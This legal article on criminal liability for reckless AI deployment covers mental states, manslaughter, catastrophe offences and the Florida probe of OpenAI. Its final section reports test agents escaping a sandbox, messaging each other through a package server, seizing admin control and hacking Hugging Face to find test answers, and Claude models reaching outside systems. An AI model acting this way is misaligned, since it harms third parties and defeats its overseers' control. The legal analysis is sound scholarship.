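# Individual criminal liability for reckless deployment of catastrophically dangerous AI

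## What must be shown to convict a person for a reckless decision

Individual criminal liability for reckless AI deployment concerns when a court may convict the people who decide to test, release or run an AI system that causes, or threatens to cause, a catastrophe. Most of these people work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Regulators can fine such a company, and victims can sue it, without establishing what any one employee knew, but a criminal court must establish this, among other things, before it can imprison someone.

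Criminal law varies from country to country, and in the United States from state to state. The most convenient common text is the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for legislatures that has no legal force of its own. The Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted the Code in 1962 and later published it with explanatory notes. The Code's foreword lists thirty-four states whose new criminal codes drew on it to some degree. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose rules on mental states show the Code's influence. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is not among the thirty-four. Its redrafted code failed to pass, so a prosecutor there would work with older statutes.

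### The elements of an offence

Suppose a landlord lets a flat with an old gas heater, and the tenant dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. For a jury to convict the landlord of homicide, the prosecution must prove his conduct, his mental element (the state of mind the crime requires, or *mens rea*) and the causal link between the conduct and the death. It must also defeat most defences that the evidence raises. The standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it applies to each element separately, so a jury that is sure the landlord was reckless but unsure that he caused the death must acquit him. New Jersey Courts' *Reckless Manslaughter* (2004), a standard jury instruction, lists the elements as causing the victim's death and doing so recklessly.

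Conduct may be an act, such as letting the flat, or an omission, such as failing to repair the heater. Under the Code, an omission generally counts only where the law imposes a duty to act, as housing law commonly does on landlords. A neighbour who noticed the blocked flue and said nothing has ordinarily committed no crime.

To prove causation, the prosecution must first show that the tenant would not have died but for what the landlord did. Because that test would also cover the friend who recommended the flat, the Code adds a limit for crimes of recklessness. The death must fall within the risk the landlord was aware of, or involve the same kind of harm and not be "too remote or accidental" to bear on his guilt. If a gas fitter had warned him about fumes but the tenant died by tripping over the heater, the warning would not make him criminally responsible for the death. Under a homicide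 instruction from the New Jersey Courts, causation may also be in doubt if the death depended too much on someone else's voluntary act. This matters for AI because the harm from a released model may depend on what a malicious user does with it.

The prosecution usually has to disprove a defence such as duress, but only once there is some evidence for it. A mistake about the facts can instead show that the defendant was not reckless. A landlord who honestly believed the heater was sound, for example, did not consciously disregard any risk. A mistake about what the law forbids seldom helps the defendant. The Code makes a narrow exception for a person who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong, including a statement in a grant of permission.

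### The four mental states

Section 2.02 of the Code ranks mental states by culpability. A landlord who causes a tenant's death could have had any of them.

| Mental state | The Code's test, applied to a death | The landlord | Homicide offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention ("purposely") | Causing the death is his "conscious object" | He blocks the flue in order to kill the tenant | Murder |
| Knowledge | He is aware that the death is "practically certain" | He seals the flue to save on repairs, aware that the tenant will almost surely die, though he does not wish it | Murder |
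| Recklessness | He "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | A fitter warns him that the flue may leak, and he lets the flat anyway so as not to lose a month's rent | Manslaughter, or murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life" |
| Negligence | He "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | He overlooks soot stains that any careful landlord would have asked a fitter to check | Negligent homicide |

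Under the Code's full definition of recklessness, the landlord must be aware of a risk that is both substantial and unjustifiable. The Code sets no percentage for a substantial risk. Whether the risk is unjustifiable depends on what he was trying to achieve and the circumstances known to him. Disregarding it must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient despite a one-in-five risk of killing him may commit no crime, but a landlord who takes a far smaller risk for a month's rent may well commit one. How the test applies when experts disagree about the size of the risk, as they do about catastrophe from AI, is disputed.

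The negligent landlord is unaware of the risk. His failure to notice it must still be a gross deviation from reasonable care, so criminal negligence is much worse than the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim. Many lawyers call it gross negligence, meaning conduct so far below a reasonable standard that it is criminal whether or not the person noticed the risk. Negligence is not enough for every crime. If the definition of an offence names no mental element, the Code requires at least recklessness.

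A landlord who strongly suspects a leak but keeps the fitter away to avoid having it confirmed gains little legal protection. Lawyers call this avoidance wilful blindness. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist.

Civil-law systems, such as those of continental Europe, categorise mental states differently. Many recognise *dolus eventualis*, a form of intention in which a person foresees a harmful result as possible and accepts it. Sachoulidou (2024) explains in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* that intention combines knowledge with will, whereas a negligent person may foresee the result but does not accept it and may have wished to avoid it. The reckless landlord could therefore be found to have acted either intentionally or negligently, depending on whether he accepted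 that someone might die or persuaded himself that no one would.

### Harm done and harm risked

Manslaughter is a result crime, so it requires a death. An endangerment offence punishes creating a risk, whether or not harm follows. If a landlord recklessly puts a tenant's life at risk but the tenant moves out in good health, the landlord has still committed the Model Penal Code's offence of recklessly endangering another person, which covers conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury".

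Under the Code's ordinary sentencing rules, manslaughter can bring up to ten years in prison, while reckless endangerment is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year. Reckless endangerment keeps that grade whether the landlord endangered one tenant or a whole tower block. The gap in penalties may seem tolerable for a faulty heater, but when a decision could kill thousands, a prosecutor must either wait for the deaths or bring a charge that the Code grades the same as simple assault.

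### Persons, companies and machines

If the landlord owns the flat through a company, the company can be a defendant too. One way to convict it under the Code is to show that the board or a senior manager authorised, commanded or recklessly tolerated the offence. The landlord is still liable for what he does in the company's name as if he had done it in his own, and a manager with primary responsibility for one of the company's legal duties is liable for recklessly failing to perform it. A chief executive is guilty only if the executive's own conduct and state of mind fit the definition of the crime, not merely because staff committed it.

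In a civil claim, the tenant's family sues for compensation and ordinarily has to show only that its case is more likely true than not. It may collect from an insurer, and nobody goes to prison. A regulatory fine does not require a victim. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. The developer itself pays the penalty, which applies to a missing document, a misleading statement or a breach of its own framework.

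*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) considers whether an AI system could itself be a criminal defendant. It opens with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that Swiss police seized in 2015. Artists had given the program $100 in bitcoin a week, and it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for an exhibition. The best-known advocate of prosecuting AI systems, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, reasons that criminal law already punishes companies, which also have no minds of their own, and that any entity that satisfies all the elements of an offence can be guilty of it. Abbott and Sarch grant that this theory is coherent and that punishing an AI might deter its makers. They reject it because it would require radical legal change and might cause confusion, including claims to rights for machines, when modest changes to the laws that target people, with wider civil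 liability, would achieve much the same result.

Panattoni (2025) reports in *Generative AI and criminal law* that most scholars would not treat AI as a criminal, because it lacks moral agency. Sachoulidou likewise finds that AI has no self-awareness or free will that could justify blame. Part of that argument assumes that AI systems can perform only one or a few specific tasks, which is no longer true of frontier models, but the point about blame does not depend on it. The Code's definition of a "person" includes human beings, companies and associations, and does not mention machines. The question is therefore which person, if any, is to blame. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers, warns that an unpredictable system may do real damage without any clearly blameworthy human behind it.

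### Deployment and catastrophic harm

Deployment, in the broad sense that matters for individual liability, is a human decision that puts an AI system where it can affect the world. The most obvious example is public release. Publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, is also deployment, and is hard to reverse once other people have copies. A developer also deploys a model by using it inside the company, or by testing it with access to outside systems such as the internet.

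Statutes define "deploy" more narrowly. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party. Making it available mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. Large developers must separately assess the catastrophic risks of internal use. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Panattoni explains, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional activity, while the company that develops the system and puts it on the market is a "provider".

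Several people and groups take part in these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards for a powerful model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's head of preparedness sets risk thresholds and determines when a release needs restrictions, according to a description SiliconANGLE (2025) published when the company was recruiting for the post. Anthropic's directors have a more direct role in some cases. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve a decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk, roughly the danger that the model adds to what other developers already create.

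A researcher acting alone may make the decision to deploy a model. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company runs its models in sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and restricts outgoing connections by default. Whoever lifts that restriction for a test has made a deployment decision, even if no customer ever sees the model. The framework assigns legal compliance to two corporate entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, but prosecuting an individual would require naming a person. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail, and an investigator would probably ask for that record first.

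SB 53 supplies a working scale for catastrophe. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, with the developer's handling of the model contributing materially to the harm. The model must also have done one of three things:

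- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Dangers do not count if they arise from information already public in much the same form or from lawful activity of the federal government. OpenAI's framework uses figures of the same order of magnitude, 50 deaths and $1 billion, but leaves out serious injuries.

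No homicide offence uses these numbers, and one death is enough for manslaughter. A cyberattack that destroyed $1 billion of property without putting anyone in physical danger would be a catastrophe by California's measure, but it would be neither manslaughter nor reckless endangerment, because those offences protect only people.

People disagree about what criminal law should do about reckless decisions to deploy catastrophically dangerous AI. Some hold that existing offences, especially manslaughter and endangerment, already cover a developer who knowingly runs a grave risk. Others want legislatures to create new offences for AI developers. A more ambitious proposal is an international crime modelled on ecocide, a proposed crime of causing severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage by unlawful or wanton acts. Still others think prosecuting individuals is the wrong approach.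 The disagreements are about whether it is reckless to run a risk that experts dispute, which court could try the case (the International Criminal Court has its own rule on the mental element), what a prosecutor could prove about awareness and causation, and whether the threat of prison would change anyone's decision to deploy.

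## The view that existing homicide and endangerment law is enough

The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, describes criminal liability as the simplest way to restrain AI companies. The state jails drunk drivers for knowingly making a crash far more likely, and Baker wants the same standard for OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals. He argues that executives who "push ahead with testing without appropriate safeguards" should face penalties, possibly including prison, because they know the technology is dangerous and are risking other people's lives and property for profit. He looks to state prosecutors because he expects nothing useful from the Trump administration's regulators or its Justice Department. In a revised column two days later, *On the Money* (2026), he wrote, "We already have laws on the books to address any damage AI causes."

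*If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, makes the same claim in its title. Its subheading raises the prospect of prosecuting executives "whenever an autonomous system they created committed a cyberattack or other unlawful acts". Doing so would go well beyond existing law, under which nobody is guilty of homicide merely because something they made killed someone.

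Baker names no offence. His examples are an AI that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, one that falsifies clinical-trial data so that a dangerous drug wins approval, and one that destroys a bank's records beyond recovery. Homicide law could cover the crashes and, with more difficulty, the drug, but not the destruction of the bank's records, because nobody dies.

The comparison with drunk driving also supports Baker's argument less than it seems to. American states have specific statutes that make it a crime to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood, usually 0.08 per cent, even if no one is hurt, rather than relying on the general law of recklessness. No statute sets a comparable limit for an AI system. The comparison is stronger when a drunk driver kills someone, because prosecutors then use the general law of homicide.

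### Manslaughter and murder

Suppose a developer's testers report that a new AI agent can break into industrial control systems, has done so unprompted, and could kill people if it reached a chemical plant. The chief executive releases it anyway to stay ahead of a rival. A month later, while working on a customer's task, the agent opens the valves at a chemical plant, releasing gas that kills 300 people.

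Section 210.3 of the Model Penal Code defines manslaughter without reference to a weapon or other instrument, so it doesn't matter that the executive acted by approving a software release. The testers' report is evidence that the executive was aware of the risk, and beating a rival is a weak justification for taking it. A prosecutor could bring one count for each death. The case would be much harder if the report had warned only of "security incidents", because manslaughter requires that the executive was aware of a risk that people would die. The two sides would also dispute whether the risk was substantial and whether the release caused the deaths.

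Section 210.2 of the Model Penal Code makes a reckless killing murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life, and leaves the jury to decide whether the recklessness was that extreme. The standard example is firing into an occupied house without wanting to hit anyone.

California's courts reach a similar result through "implied malice", which covers someone who consciously disregards a danger to human life. In People v. Watson (1981), the California Supreme Court allowed a murder charge against a drunk driver who had run a red light, narrowly missed one car, and then sped on and hit another, killing a mother and her six-year-old daughter.

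People v. Knoller (2007) is closer to the case of an autonomous system. Marjorie Knoller kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. A vet had warned that they were dangerous, and witnesses described about thirty times the dogs had threatened people or escaped control. In 2001 one of them, unmuzzled, killed a neighbour in the hallway. Knoller had not wanted the attack and tried to stop it. The California Supreme Court held that implied malice required awareness of a danger to life, not just of a risk of serious injury. The trial court then reinstated her murder conviction, with a sentence of fifteen years to life.

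Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, made a similar comparison in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). He said the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what it does, although he hesitated to put AI models in quite that category. He spoke after several companies had disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, in OpenAI's case the AI development hub Hugging Face. Tucker reports that some legal experts think criminal investigators would face an extremely high burden, partly because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to break into networks. That lack of evidence is a serious obstacle to a charge that depends on intent, but it would matter much less in a manslaughter case, since Knoller was convicted even though she had not trained her dog to kill.

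### Endangerment when nobody dies

If the operators of the chemical plant had closed the valves in time, they could still be charged with reckless endangerment under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, and the prosecutor would not have to name a victim. State courts have sometimes read the offence more narrowly. In Commonwealth v. Trowbridge (1978), a Pennsylvania appeal court held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone was not reckless endangerment, because the defendant had no actual ability to inflict harm. Under that reading, the prosecution would need expert evidence that the model could have killed somebody in the conditions of its release, even if it could prove that executives feared the model was dangerous.

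California has no general offence of reckless endangerment, though it punishes specific kinds, such as reckless driving and putting a child at risk. An executive in San Francisco who knowingly released a model capable of killing people would therefore have committed no general endangerment offence under state law if no one was harmed. This is a large gap in Baker's argument, since the drunk drivers in his example go to jail whether or not they hit anyone.

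### Causing or risking a catastrophe

Section 220.2 of the Code reads as if it were written for disasters caused by new technology. A person commits a felony by recklessly causing a catastrophe through "explosion, fire, flood, avalanche, collapse of building", the release of poison gas or radioactive material, some "other harmful or destructive force or substance", or "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". A separate provision makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly create a risk of catastrophe "in the employment of fire, explosives or other dangerous means listed" in the felony offence. Another applies to a person who caused or assented to the dangerous act and then recklessly fails to take reasonable measures to prevent the disaster. This could cover an executive who learns after release that a model is lethal and leaves it running.

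Unlike homicide, this offence extends to property, so it could in principle cover Baker's ruined bank. Only some states adopted it. Pennsylvania did so in section 3302 of its Crimes Code, which sets much heavier penalties for the catastrophe offences than the Model Penal Code does.

| Offence | Harm needed | Maximum under the Code | Maximum in Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder by extreme indifference | A death | Life | 40 years (third-degree murder) |
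| Reckless manslaughter | A death | 10 years | Usually 5 years (involuntary manslaughter) |
| Recklessly causing a catastrophe | A catastrophe | 5 years | 10 years |
| Recklessly risking a catastrophe | None | 1 year | 7 years |
| Reckless endangerment | None | 1 year | 2 years |

A person in Pennsylvania can face a longer sentence for risking a catastrophe that never happens than for one count of involuntary manslaughter. The state's Supreme Court held in Commonwealth v. Hughes (1976) that "catastrophe" means widespread injury or damage.

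Prosecutors have used section 3302 against business owners. In May 2000 a Philadelphia pier with a nightclub on it collapsed into the Delaware River, killing three women. The prosecution alleged that the pier's owner and the club's operator knew the structure was failing and opened that night anyway. In Commonwealth v. Karetny (2005), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the evidence was enough to try them for risking a catastrophe. Neither man had triggered the collapse, but both had allegedly kept a business running on something they knew was dangerous. A developer does the same if it keeps using a model internally after its own tests show that the model is unsafe.

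Whether "dangerous means" could include software depends on how the harm comes about. The question hardly arises in the chemical plant example, because the harm comes from poison gas, which is on the list. The same would be true if an AI agent opened the gates of a dam. The prosecutor would have to connect the executive to the gas or the flood, but would not have to persuade a court that software is a destructive force.

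An attack that shut down hospitals or wiped out financial records would have to come under "any other means", which covers it if taken literally. Pennsylvania prosecutors have used section 3302 for another unlisted means, a speeding train. They charged an Amtrak driver, Brandon Bostian, with causing a catastrophe after he took a bend at more than twice the speed limit in 2015. The train derailed, killing eight people. Two judges dismissed the case before trial, other judges revived it, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of all charges.

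A developer's lawyers would reply that general words at the end of a list take their meaning from the items before them, which here are all physical. In Yates v. United States (2015), the US Supreme Court used this kind of reasoning to hold that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a statute about destroying records. But the Code requires courts to follow the fair meaning of its terms, and Pennsylvania has a similar rule. A court could rule for either side on the completed offence.

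The risking offence is harder to extend to software. It covers only the means "listed", and a defendant can argue that means covered only by a catch-all phrase are not listed. The offence is therefore least likely to cover software that only risked a financial or medical disaster. A prosecutor who wanted to act before a disaster would have the best chance by showing that the model created a risk of fire, flood or a release of gas.

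### Gross negligence in England

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so English law matters too. In England, gross negligence manslaughter carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and a defendant can be guilty without having noticed the risk. In the leading case, R v Adomako (1994), a tube came loose from a patient's ventilator during an eye operation, and the anaesthetist, John Adomako, failed for several minutes to see what was wrong. The patient later died. The House of Lords upheld his conviction and held that the prosecution must prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, that he breached it and so caused the death, and that the breach was bad enough to be criminal. The judges admitted that the last requirement is somewhat circular, since jurors are in effect told to convict if they think the conduct was criminal.

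Because of R v Rose (2017), gross negligence manslaughter is much less suited to a careless developer who never thought about the danger than it seems. Honey Rose, an optometrist, gave a seven-year-old boy a routine eye test and did not look properly at the images of the back of his eyes. They showed swelling that would have led any competent optometrist to refer him urgently to a hospital. He died five months later from a build-up of fluid on the brain. A jury convicted Rose, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that a serious and obvious risk of death must have been reasonably foreseeable from what the defendant knew at the time of the breach, not from what she would have known if she had done her job properly.

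A safety test that a developer never runs is like the unexamined image in Rose. If Rose applies, a company that never tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons could argue that it knew of nothing making a risk of death obvious, whereas a company that ran the tests and ignored the results could not. Prosecutors could answer that, after years of published warnings, the danger of releasing an untested frontier model is obvious. That may be right for the most capable systems, but the Court of Appeal said that a risk is not obvious if it might only become apparent on further investigation.

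England also has a little-noticed offence that does not require a death. Under section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, a person commits public nuisance if their act creates a risk of serious harm to the public and they intend that consequence or are reckless about it. Serious harm includes death, injury and damage to property. The offence is not limited to listed means of causing harm, and the maximum sentence is ten years. The government promoted it mainly as a measure against disruptive protest. A defendant can plead a reasonable excuse, and a developer with a useful product would do so. On its wording, though, section 78 comes closer to covering a reckless AI release than anything in the Model Penal Code.

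### Officers who could have prevented the violation

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American prosecutors can sometimes convict an executive without proving awareness. The doctrine began with United States v. Dotterweich (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them. Some of the drugs it shipped were adulterated or misbranded, in violation of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Congress had put the burden on people in a position to protect the public, who could bear it better than customers who could not protect themselves.

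In United States v. Park (1975), the Court held that a corporate officer is responsible for a violation if he had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent it has a defence. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found rodents again on a second visit. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted, but the Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250.

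Few executives have gone to prison this way. Austin DeCoster and his son Peter ran Quality Egg, the Iowa company behind a 2010 salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. They pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and prosecutors accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison. They appealed, arguing that it was unconstitutional to imprison someone for an offence that required no guilty mind. The appeal court upheld the sentences by two votes to one in United States v. DeCoster (2016), stressing that the sentences were short and that the men were held liable for their own failure to run the farms properly.

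This constitutional worry has kept the doctrine from spreading to serious crimes. American courts allow convictions without proof of awareness mainly for regulatory offences with light penalties. A first violation of the food and drug statute, for example, carries at most a year in prison if there was no intent to defraud. In Staples v. United States (1994), the government argued that it did not have to prove knowledge to convict someone of possessing a machine gun, an offence that carried up to ten years. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because of the long sentence.

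The doctrine also holds an officer responsible only if the company has broken a criminal prohibition. No such prohibition exists for releasing a dangerous general-purpose model, and the penalties in California's SB 53 are civil. The head of a frontier developer whose chatbot helped someone make a nerve agent therefore could not be liable under the doctrine. The food and drug statute does cover medical devices, which can include software, so the head of a company that sold an adulterated diagnostic AI could be liable on the same basis as Park.

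### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has begun to test existing law against a frontier developer. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University, and a year later Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy.

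Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier based his criminal investigation of OpenAI on a theory of complicity. His office explained in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) that under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible for it as the perpetrator. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. He conceded to FOX 13 News that applying corporate criminal liability to AI was "uncharted territory".

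Complicity is poorly suited to reckless deployment because Florida's standard jury instruction requires the helper to have consciously intended the crime. ChatGPT is not a legal person, and OpenAI can form an intention only through the people who work for it. Nobody has suggested that any of them wanted the shooting to happen.

Manslaughter by culpable negligence, another Florida offence, would avoid the problem of intent. It covers a course of conduct that the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. That likelihood would still be hard to prove for a product that very large numbers of people use harmlessly every day.

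The investigators began by subpoenaing OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, organisation charts for three dates and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT. The charts could help identify who made a decision. The published list of requests does not include safety test results or internal warnings about releasing a model, which prosecutors would need to prove recklessness.

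Uthmeier seems to recognise the gap. In September he asked of executives, "How aware were they of the behaviors of the crimes that took place?", according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Erie Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, would also build cases around what executives knew and when, as the US government did with tobacco companies. The government's tobacco suit was civil, however, which makes it a weaker precedent for criminal charges. Meyer also points to a case with better evidence of awareness, a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's account before the shooting and that staff had recommended intervening, but that the company decided against it.

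OpenAI denies responsibility for the Florida shooting. Its spokesman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal (Delaney, 2026). In a victim's civil suit, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both arguments would apply in a criminal trial, where prosecutors would have to prove awareness, and would also have to prove a legal duty if their case relied on a failure to call the police.

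In late April Uthmeier widened the investigation to the murders of two University of South Florida students, because the suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. The investigation was still open in September, and no charges had been announced against OpenAI or anyone who works there. Meyer describes Altman as a target, but the official announcement named only the company.

Altman is a defendant in the separate civil suit that Florida filed on 1 June, which accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. A federal judge sent that suit back to state court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), Uthmeier asked the court on 28 September for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

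On 8 September, Uthmeier proposed a new law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. His office did not specify what prosecutors would have to prove about knowledge or intent, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Lawmakers will not consider the plan until March unless the governor or legislators call a special session, according to CBS News's *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Uthmeier has gone further than any other official in applying existing law to an AI company, yet he does not appear confident that it is enough. He may, however, think existing law is adequate and simply want a clearer statute.

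### Laws written for physical dangers

Only the catastrophe offence depends on a list of physical means. The objection to Baker that legislatures wrote these offences with guns, cars and buildings in mind therefore matters little for homicide. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself in text messages and phone calls. Her words were enough for the conviction, although she was miles away when he died.

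The distance between developer and victim is a harder problem. Carter knew whose life was at stake, and the owner of a failing pier can see who is standing on it. A developer releases a model to millions of strangers, almost all of them harmless, and any deaths may come months later and result from someone else's choices. Criminal law can apply even when the defendant doesn't know the victims, as it did in the DeCosters' case, where the victims were people who ate their eggs. But egg producers work under detailed rules about hygiene and testing, and a jury can measure their conduct against those rules. There is much less agreement about what a careful developer of frontier models does. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish may partly fill the gap, because an executive who overrode the company's own written limits would have difficulty arguing that the decision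 was reasonable.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before impact but did not correctly identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was in control. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

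## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents as a test of computer-crime law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents took data but injured nobody and put no lives at risk, so homicide law doesn't apply and the natural charge is hacking. A person who did the same could expect prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute in the United States, but nobody at OpenAI broke into the systems or asked the agents to do so.

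### From the test to the disclosure

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that researchers had turned off the filters that OpenAI's public products use to block dangerous hacking requests, so that they could test the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal server that was connected to the internet.

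OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, according to its technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using the package server to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. The law professor Peter Salib says in the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026) that the team did not raise the alarm. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The package server crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had exploited. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

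By 8 July agents were on the internet again, this time through a flaw in the server software that its developer did not know about. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used login details that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online, along with flaws in the company's own software, to run code on its servers and download four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over five days. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the test and a related one.

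Hugging Face contacted law enforcement and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, because agents were by then attacking its internal network. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model that had done most of the hacking.

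A prosecutor would probably focus on the decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after staff found that agents had seized control of a server. OpenAI could say in its defence that it made repairs before resuming. The leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), although another team had seen it in May. Outside reviewers have not established who knew what. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review did not cover the company's personnel decisions, as Frazier and colleagues point out.

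OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, and it found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports Anthropic's explanation that a "misconfiguration" had left some test environments connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic looks more careless about containment than OpenAI, whose agents had to break through a barrier, but its mistake is no better evidence that anyone meant to enter another organisation's computers.

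### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The Act's offences differ in what the defendant must have intended. The table shows the clauses closest to the Hugging Face intrusion, as they stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*.

| Clause | Mental element for the access | Mental element for the harm | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C): obtaining information | Intention | None | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases, such as when the information is worth over $5,000 |
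| (a)(4): computer fraud | Knowledge, plus intent to defraud | None beyond the intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A): damage by transmitting code | No access required, but the defendant must knowingly transmit the code | Intention | 10 years if the harm is serious, or life if the defendant knowingly or recklessly causes death |
| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intention | Recklessness | 5 years if the harm is serious, otherwise 1 |
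| (a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Intention | None | 1 year |

Most of the case under (a)(2)(C) would be easy to prove. The clause applies to any "protected computer", which includes practically every machine on the internet. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission and obtained information. It doesn't matter that nobody profited. But the clause applies only to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI's staff had built a sandbox to keep the agents away from other people's computers. However badly the sandbox worked, it is evidence that they didn't intend to break into Hugging Face.

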